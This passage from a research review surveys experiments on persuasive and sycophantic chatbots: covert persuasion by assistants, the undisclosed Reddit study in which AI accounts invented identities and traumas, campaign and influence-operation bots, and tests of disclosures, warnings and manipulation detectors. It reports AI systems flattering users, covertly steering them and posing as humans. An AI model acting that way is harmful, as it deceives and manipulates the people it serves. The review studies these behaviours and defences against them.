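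The researchers then ran three experiments. In two, people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The table shows the effect of sycophancy relative to the non-sycophantic reply or model.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
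|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the tone nor the label made a significant difference. A preprint of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that the sycophantic replies less often mentioned the other person or considered their point of view. This may explain the effect on willingness to repair the relationship, and it again suggests that what a model leaves out matters.

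None of these experiments had a group that received no advice. In the imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply told people they were in the wrong, so the difference between the groups combines the effect of support with the effect of criticism. The live chats were more realistic, and the sycophantic model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. But people described their own conflicts, so a person who felt more in the right afterward was not necessarily mistaken.

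*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* included a no-chat group and found an effect in the opposite direction. Each of the 1,500 participants made 10 of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or whether to support a policy, and said which way they leaned before any chat. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for people's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it reduced the gap between people who initially leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations.

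The version with the more sycophantic prompt had less of this effect, but it did not widen the gap relative to no chat. Sycophancy therefore pushed people towards their initial leaning, but the useful information in the advice usually outweighed it. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made people more confident, both on these questions and on matters of preference, where nobody could check whether the confidence was justified. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

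The results probably conflict largely because the subjects differ. Someone deciding how to split an investment may welcome a consideration they had missed, and one good counterargument can outweigh several flattering ones. In a quarrel, the chatbot gets only one side's account and has few facts to correct it with. The 30 decisions are varied, but few people care about them as much as they care about a friendship.

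### What repeated use adds

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot left people more certain of their views than the challenging one did, but no more certain than the neutral one did. Without the neutral chatbot for comparison, researchers could have attributed to sycophancy a difference that the challenging chatbot produced.

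The clearest effects were on how users felt about their relationships with other people. At the end of the experiment, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They were slightly less satisfied with their social life (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment with 500 people who tried all three chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and understood them.

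By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked their chatbot less when it was more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot in that study was already agreeable, so the two findings are compatible if people prefer some agreement to none but dislike too much of it.

An assistant can also change whom people want to talk to without recommending itself. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

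| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show what a month without it would have done. But the impersonal group barely changed, which suggests that personal conversation caused the shift, rather than familiarity with the product. The groups already differed before the trial by more than chance would normally produce (31.6% compared with 20.2%). After Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, the personal and free-choice groups had still moved significantly further towards AI than the impersonal group. The fall in the share who would choose a human was significantly larger only in the personal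 group. All these figures are stated preferences, and the researchers did not record whom people actually turned to.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personalisation strengthens such effects. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. After the first session, people were less inclined to take advice from the two personalised versions than from the third, by 0.34 and 0.39 points on the rating scale. The version with memory had no earlier conversations to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise probably put people off.

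Willingness to take advice then rose by about 0.08 points per session with the ordinary chatbot. It rose by 0.05 points more per session with the questionnaire version, which would close about half of that version's initial gap by the fifth day. In a separate test, personalisation did not make people accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions for using a household object. Over these five days, repeated use did more than personalisation to make people receptive to advice. But the experiment had no group without a chatbot, so some of the increase may reflect growing familiarity with the task.

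These three trials concerned personal matters, but an eight-week field experiment on political persuasion included a group that used an unmodified chatbot. Five days also gave the assistant little time to learn about a user. By the last session, the version with memory could draw on only four earlier conversations of 15 to 20 minutes each.

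## Field experiments and evidence from real use

Researchers paid people to have nearly all the conversations described so far. Field experiments test persuasion in settings closer to ordinary life, such as an assistant that people use for their own purposes or an online forum. Campaigns and governments have also begun using chatbots to persuade people, though they rarely measure the results well.

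### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment in which 3,160 people were randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

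Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation.

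The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size and nobody dropped out, chance could move the difference between two of them by 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations either way, depending on how well people's first answers predict their last. An effect above about 0.12 is therefore unlikely, and 0.12 is only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

There are several possible reasons for the gap. The topic may seldom have come up, or the covert arguments may have been weak when it did. The average effect depends on both:

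average effect = share of users reached × effect on each user reached

The overall average of 0.034 doesn't show how much the chatbot moved the users who raised the topic. The effect on each of them would be 0.034 if every user raised it, but 0.34, almost as much as in the open conversation, if only one in ten did.

Other experiments suggest that secrecy alone is not the explanation. The petition chatbots hid their aim and still collected many signatures. In the e-book experiment, telling the chatbot to hide its intent only halved its effect. In both cases, though, the whole conversation was about what the chatbot was promoting. An assistant helping someone with a household budget can perhaps add only a sentence or two about economic policy and still be useful.

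Fading may also matter. The open conversation came at the end of the experiment, while a covert argument could have come at any point in the preceding eight weeks. In the British political experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If secrecy halved the effect and fading then removed 60% of what was left, each user reached would have moved by

0.36 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

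and the observed average would follow if about half the users had raised the topic. These discounts come from other settings, so the calculation shows only that the result doesn't require the topic to have been very rare.

Part of the gap between 0.36 and 0.034 may reflect demand effects rather than persuasion. Participants who guess a study's hypothesis may answer to fit it. This could inflate the 0.36 but hardly the 0.034, since people who see a few covert arguments over two months have little chance to guess the hypothesis.

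Kalla's experiment is the best evidence so far on what happens when an assistant's operator secretly tries to sway its users, because it combines random assignment with weeks of use. However, it tested persuasion on only one policy, and the assistant waited for the topic to come up. An operator could instead have the assistant raise the topic, which would reach more people but give them more reason to notice the attempt.

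### Weekly sessions and telephone calls

Two other projects went beyond the single typed chat, though researchers still arranged the conversations. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,080 conversations from 770 Italian adults, who each talked with one model about one topic once a week for four weeks. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large, and the topics were climate change, anxiety about maths, and health misinformation.

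Each session had ten exchanges. Participants had to write at least 50 words in their first message, and cards on the screen encouraged them to challenge the model by asking for details, giving counterarguments or questioning its certainty. The software also added hidden instructions to what participants typed. These told the model to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, keep its replies to about 100 words, and never let the participant change the subject, which people can do freely in ordinary use.

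After each session, participants rated, from 1 to 100, how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. Self-reported change is a weaker measure than a comparison of answers given before and after a conversation, because people may misremember their earlier view or may want to appear open-minded. Every participant talked to an AI, so the data can show how responses changed over four weeks but not what would have happened without the conversations.

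Of the 2,644 survey panel members who registered for the study, fewer than a third (814) completed all four sessions, and 770 remained after quality checks. Those who finished were probably more willing than most to argue with a chatbot every week.

Researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue University tested AI persuasion by telephone in an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes the method. About 4,300 Americans received an AI call lasting two to three minutes. The system transcribed their speech, passed it to GPT-4o and read out the reply in one of 14 synthetic voices. It asked for the person's view on either defence spending or aid to the poor, then gave several arguments for the opposite view.

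On average, people moved towards the AI's position, and they moved further on defence than on aid to the poor. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. Women changed their answers more than men, although this doesn't show that gender was the cause.

The experiment suggests that AI can persuade people without long written messages full of statistics, since two or three minutes of speech leave little room for statistics. But participants had agreed to take part and knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI, so the result may not apply to voters who get an unexpected call and can hang up.

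### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich studied persuasion on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a mark called a delta.

According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, 34 AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments over four months. The system inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation from their earlier posts and tailored its arguments to match. Some accounts claimed professional expertise, described personal trauma, or presented themselves as members of a racial, religious or political group. At least some had instructions to ignore the ethical implications of what they wrote.

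The forum's users had not consented, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They objected to the secrecy, the invented identities and the profiling. In an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the Zurich team reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. After the protests, the team decided not to publish a full paper.

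The reported advantage is large, but it is hard to know how much to trust it without a full paper. The human rate comes from ordinary users' comments, many of which are presumably quick remarks that nobody expected to be persuasive. The AI accounts could also claim whatever life story suited the argument, while most people are limited to their own. A fairer comparison would have randomly assigned each post to an AI or to a person seriously trying to persuade.

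The experiment is still some of the only evidence about persuasion among people who did not know they were in a study. Its results are therefore free of the demand effects and payment that complicate most others. The people it used considered it unethical because they had not been told, but telling them would have changed how they behaved. *How Far Did They Go?* argues for studying the comments anyway, because ignoring such cases would leave researchers discussing AI persuasion in the abstract while the systems continue to develop.

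### The cost of finding a listener

Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most chatbot experiments measure only acceptance, because their participants have already agreed to receive the message. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of both steps.

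Two experiments on acceptance compared chatbots with campaign videos. In the first, a survey experiment with 5,198 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants that undocumented immigrants should be able to pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's video raised it by 0.35. After five weeks, both effects were about 0.2 points. In the second experiment, which covered three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

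To measure how many people would receive the message, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. In a second campaign, they offered $1 for a conversation. Even with this offer, only 102 of the 8,253 people the advertisement reached wrote at least one message, and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two.

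To estimate the cost of persuading one person, the researchers then divided the cost of each contact by its assumed effect a month later. Advertising and running the model cost $3.68 per conversation in the unpaid campaign. If each conversation raises support by 5 percentage points, persuading one person costs $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per person persuaded |
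|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid invitation on Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the published version of the paper puts the chatbot's cost at $48 to $75. The chatbot's apparent cost advantage over advertisements depends almost entirely on one assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the videos' effect would survive outside a survey, where nobody tells people to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1% for the videos but assumed that 100% of the chatbot's effect would survive.

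Given the paper's other figures, the cost of persuading someone with an advertisement is $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives. That is $100 if 1% survives and about $7 if 14% survives, which is the median expert estimate. Advertisements become cheaper than even the cheapest chatbot once a little over 2% of their effect survives. The researchers chose 1% because real campaigns often have very small effects and experts tend to be overconfident, and they acknowledge that they may be overstating the chatbot's effect. At the median expert estimate, though, chatbots would cost roughly seven to ten times as much as advertisements.

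The chatbot figures are probably too low for another reason. The Meta campaigns counted a single message as a conversation, whereas the typical participant in the survey experiments wrote four messages. Chen and colleagues also noticed in the transcripts that people from Prolific were more willing to engage than people from Meta. In addition, a "persuaded voter" in this model is someone who comes to support a policy, and winning that support is easier than changing someone's vote.

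Reach is a separate problem from price. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so talking to every one of them would persuade about 5,500. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000, and perhaps fewer, because people respond better to a university than to a campaign. The researchers conclude that traditional methods are easier to scale. Their estimate of 21,000 people for a month of YouTube advertisements doesn't obviously support this, but it also relies on the 1% assumption. At 14%, the estimate would be 294,000.

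Newer models are better at the second step, persuading the people who respond. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. If a newer model were twice as persuasive, the cost per person would halve to between $24 and $37, but the number of people who respond to the invitation would not increase.

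Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, concludes that, in general, getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. The laboratory results are compatible with this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-argued professional canvassers, but canvassers also have to get strangers to open the door and keep listening.

Using AI may even make attention harder to get. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked people in the United States and the UK to evaluate different kinds of campaign contact. People rated contact lower when it tried to persuade and when it used AI. A campaign that hides its use of AI avoids part of this drop in ratings until somebody finds out.

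### Chatbots in election campaigns

Campaigns have been trying out persuasive AI since at least December 2023, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported on "Ashley", an AI caller used by Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania. Ashley had made thousands of calls, and its developers said no campaign had used interactive AI calls before.

By the 2026 midterm elections, campaigns that used chatbots usually did so by text message. One company, Convos, sends mass texts for candidates and hopes that recipients will reply to a chatbot built from the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points (Deseret News, 2026). Recipients can write back at any time during the campaign. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with such systems, which can hold thousands of conversations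 a day. Among them was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to restrict new data centres.

Few people reply to campaign chatbots. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Subtext, which sells such a system with the AI company aKillion, reports a 2% response rate to nearly 71,000 texts. That figure comes from marketing material, so it is probably not unusually low.

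Two per cent of 71,000 is about 1,400 people. If a conversation had the lasting 5-percentage-point effect that Chen and colleagues assume, the campaign would have persuaded about 70 of them. Even the 21-point effect of Kalla's open conversation would mean only about 300. People who reply to a candidate's text are also probably more sympathetic than the average voter. They may still be worth reaching for other reasons, such as getting supporters to vote.

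Campaigns also use chatbots to collect information about voters. According to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, the bots record what each voter wants from a representative, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. A chatbot that changes few minds directly might still improve the advertisements that everyone else sees. None of the experiments on personalisation tested this, because they used information about a person only to persuade that same person.

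A chatbot already has the attention of voters who consult it of their own accord, whereas a campaign has to find them. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) describes a meeting where strategists discussed reports that meaningful numbers of people had used AI to research and fill in their ballots. One voter had felt overwhelmed by 61 candidates for governor.

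People may also be easy to influence on this choice. Someone choosing among 61 names probably knows little about most of them, and has asked for advice. Lin and colleagues' chatbots influenced people far more on a little-known ballot measure than on the contest between Trump and Harris.

Campaigns can try to influence these answers without controlling the assistant. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised Democratic campaigns to state their candidates' positions on specific issues clearly online. Chatbots drew on party platforms and campaign websites, and often cited YouTube clips of old interviews.

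The answers may also differ between users. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states during the four days before the midterms (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, CITP Blog, 2026). Each person asked the same questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI then rated the answers on a scale from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

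What ChatGPT said about the election "depends on who's asking", to quote the paper's title. Comparing answers with and without memory in the same account is a good way to isolate the effect of personalisation, and asking twice shows how much the answers vary by chance. But the audit measured only what ChatGPT wrote, so it can't show whether the answers changed anyone's vote. An answer that leans towards what the user already believes would be more likely to strengthen that belief than to change it.

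Kalla's result suggests that an operator who controls an assistant has little influence over people who use it for things other than politics. It is weaker evidence about people who ask the assistant how to vote, because they are seeking a political conversation.

### Covert influence operations

Governments can also use chatbots to write posts, articles and comments meant to influence people abroad. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations run from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT in this way. The first report described five operations. According to Tadepalli, none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Several used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because few other people did.

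Tadepalli also describes hundreds of fake accounts that argued against export controls and for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts they changed anyone's mind, but nobody measured their effect.

The five influence operations in OpenAI's first report fit the argument that the main obstacle is getting attention, because ChatGPT could write posts for them but could not get people to read them. However, these operations used much older models than those now available, and OpenAI's reports leave out operators who avoid detection or run an open model on their own computers. Those operators may well be the more competent ones.

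### Whether larger effects would be visible

Tadepalli argues that if persuasion were as powerful as the laboratory results suggest, its effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If those advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

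This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but we can infer little from it about conversational AI. An AI-generated advertisement is an ordinary advertisement that is cheaper to produce, and the experiments do not suggest that it should be unusually persuasive. Poll errors also have many causes, and there is no way to observe whether Republicans would have lost by more without the advertisements.

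Smaller effects would not show up in election results at all. Suppose that a campaign texts every voter in a state, 2% reply, and each conversation raises support by 5 percentage points. Support in the whole electorate rises by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points, far less than the four-point polling error. Even a randomised experiment would struggle to detect it. For the usual 5% threshold, an 80% chance of detection and an evenly divided electorate, the number of people needed in each group is about

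*n* ≈ 4 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the effect as a proportion. An effect of 0.1 points (*d* = 0.001) needs about 4 million people per group. An effect of 1 point, the size that Kalla reports for covert persuasion, needs about 40,000, although adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce both numbers.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) also doubts that AI yet outperforms professionals outside the lab, but stresses how little anyone knows. Linch considers AI's persuasive abilities harder to assess than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity, partly because persuasion involves much more than arguing with someone in a chat, such as building relationships, holding people's attention and changing what a whole group takes for granted. A survey taken before and after one conversation would miss most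 of that.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Tadepalli's evidence makes it unlikely that chatbots changed many votes in 2026, and the reply rates give a good reason why. But it does not rule out an effect of a fraction of a percentage point, which could decide a very close race. The argument about attention applies to campaigns and foreign governments, which have to find listeners, but much less to an assistant whose users already ask it about the subject.

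## Experiments on disclosure, warnings and other protections

Developers can limit what a chatbot does, for instance by instructing it to make only accurate claims. Most other protections change what the user knows. Researchers have tested the effects of telling people that they are talking to an AI, that the AI is trying to persuade them, or that it is biased.

A disclosure or warning may help people reject more bad advice while still taking good advice, or it may only make them more distrustful, so that they reject more of both. Researchers can tell these effects apart only by testing both misleading and honest chatbots, and most trials have used just one kind.

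### Knowing that the speaker is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a notice in the week before the rule took effect. One group saw no notice, while another saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points without the notice and 13.1 points with it.

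People learned little from the label. At least 98% of each group, including the group that saw no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Researchers have to deceive some participants to test whether it matters who people think they are talking to.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether a chatbot's arguments work differently when people think they come from an expert rather than an AI. Each of 955 people described a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o then argued against it with facts for two rounds. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI tool and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and the label made no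 significant difference. In the "expert" group, 45% wrote comments showing that they thought the expert was human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

In *From People to Prompts*, the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino (2026) describes studies with Jung that found a different result. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They thought they were talking either to a chatbot or to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against their initial view. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many described its position as fixed, so participants in the main studies probably saw little point in arguing. Tomaino's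 summary does not say how large the effect was.

Both results can be true, because the two projects compared the AI with different kinds of people. People may be less willing to argue with an expert than with another participant, so an AI may have an advantage over a participant but not over an expert. The subject probably matters too. On a question of taste, people have little besides their own objections to counter the other side's case, whereas specific evidence against a conspiracy theory may change someone's mind even if they argue back.

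*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) supports the idea that perceived expertise matters. Participants all talked to the same chatbot but thought it was a human expert, a layperson or ChatGPT. Belief change increased when they thought it was an expert, but not when they thought it was ChatGPT. In Boissin and colleagues' trial, the authority of an "expert" may therefore have hidden a disadvantage of seeming human.

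However, a chatbot reduced belief in Covid-19 conspiracy theories more when it was presented as human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) presented a chatbot either as an AI or as a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Belief fell by 7 points with the AI label and about 13 with the human label. People saw the supposed human as more neutral, but the label made no significant difference to how much they argued back. The researchers suggest that people are warier of AI on health, and that attitudes to AI may have become more negative since Boissin and colleagues' trial.

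The gap between the human and AI labels may be partly an artefact of who was excluded. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, because they doubted that they were talking to a human. Such people may also doubt their partner's arguments, and the AI-label group had no matching exclusion. If those 87 people had been included and had not changed their minds at all, the average fall in the human-label group would have been just under 9 points, close to the 7 points in the AI-label group.

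Believing that the speaker is an AI can therefore make people more or less likely to be persuaded, depending on the subject and on who they would otherwise think was speaking. Neither effect means that people are better at distinguishing true claims from false ones, because they can't tell whether a claim is true just from knowing that an AI made it.

### Knowing that the AI intends to persuade

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group. In the main analysis, adding the instructions reduced the rise by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 policy issues.

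People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, although they were not significantly angrier. They considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A campaign therefore has good reason not to disclose its instructions voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, since they are only as reliable as the organisation that makes them.

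The trial may overstate what an ordinary disclosure would achieve. Learning that a chatbot has instructions to hide its purpose is itself a reason for suspicion, and a campaign that openly states its purpose would have no reason to give it such instructions. In the election experiments, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed some minds.

A warning can also work without revealing anything about the particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short paragraph of general advice on 3,208 Americans. The advice was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and may emphasise one side of an issue.

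In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points (95% interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the effect by 3.2 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Also revealing which side the chatbot would argue for reduced it only slightly more, by 3.5 points. These results and the failure of the plain AI label suggest that the useful part of a disclosure is telling people that an AI may have a motive.

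Combining the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warning reduced the change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). In points, the average reduction was 2.1, compared with an average change of 8.4 without a warning, which is a reduction of about a quarter. The two estimates probably differ because the calculations weight the experiments differently. The warning clearly helped, but the estimate of about half is less certain than its interval suggests.

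Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which was not significant (the interval ran from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7). Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the protection was specific to political persuasion. The result is fair evidence against a general loss of trust, but a person could trust AI as much as before with recipes and still dismiss all its claims about housing, true or false. The chatbots in this project argued for one side, as did those in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, so neither project shows whether people also became harder to inform. Orchinik and Rand leave that question to future research.

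Warnings also create an unusual risk of demand effects. Someone who has just read that chatbots manipulate people may not want to admit on a rating scale that a chatbot changed their mind. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment reduces this risk a little by including a choice of where to donate $100, but that choice is only one of the five items averaged to produce the outcome.

### Being told that the AI is biased

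Politicians and technology executives increasingly accuse chatbots of political bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether such accusations make people harder to persuade. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1, which was told to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

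Before the chat, one group saw a blank screen and another read that AI models have biases that companies try to correct. Two other groups read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the group without a warning. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, a reduction in persuasion of

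(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28%

with a 95% interval from 16% to 40%. Among people who had held the belief strongly, the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

The stronger warning also made people write and argue more. They became less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions, and their trust in AI fell slightly.

This is the clearest case of a warning that made people distrust a chatbot without helping them judge whether it was right. The chatbot's task was to correct misconceptions, and the warning left more people holding theirs. Democrats and Republicans also received opposite warnings about the same model, so at least one warning was wrong. A political party could evidently use an unfounded accusation of bias to make its supporters harder to correct. Even with the stronger warning, though, the chatbot's corrective effect was almost three-quarters as large as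 it was without a warning.

### Warnings during the conversation

Unlike a notice at the start of a conversation, a warning beside a particular reply can tell people which parts to question. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that gives such warnings. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half of them saw a notice after the third reply and labels on each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained the motive behind it.

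People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 3.3 points for those who had it. The labels worked even though most people did not confront the chatbot. They simply carried on with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%.

This result shows what labels could achieve if detection were nearly perfect. The researchers had the chatbot plan each tactic before writing, and the interface took its labels from that plan, which a company secretly manipulating its users would not provide. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two researchers agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), and a language model's labels matched either researcher's barely more often than chance would predict (0.01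 to 0.11).

All participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how people would treat honest advice with the interface switched on. General trust in AI fell in both groups, but the researchers measured it after revealing the manipulation to everyone. The belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who saw the labels.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings from a detector whose only input was the conversation. An animated dog beside the chat barked when the detector found one of five tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with GPT-4o, which was instructed to use a tactic in 10 of its 28 replies. Some participants got a briefing on the tactics beforehand instead of warnings during the chat.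 The table shows how often each group of 30 followed the suggestions that came with a tactic, and how often it flagged those replies with a button.

| Protection | Suggestions followed | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning during the chat | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

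Only the warning that people could dismiss significantly reduced compliance. It did not make them flag more replies or report more manipulation afterwards, so people can resist steering without reporting that they noticed it. Requiring a written reply had no detectable benefit, although the researchers had expected it to work best because making people stop and think has reduced overreliance on AI in some simpler tasks.

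The groups are too small to rank the methods. The dismissable warning did 6 points better than the briefing, but the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points either way, so a briefing may work just as well.

The detector also raised false alarms. In the group with dismissable warnings, it missed about one of the 10 scripted tactics on average and flagged four of the other 18 replies, so nearly a third of its warnings were for replies with no scripted tactic. It still did much better than Smith and colleagues' detector, probably because GPT-4o's instructions made the tactics easy to recognise.

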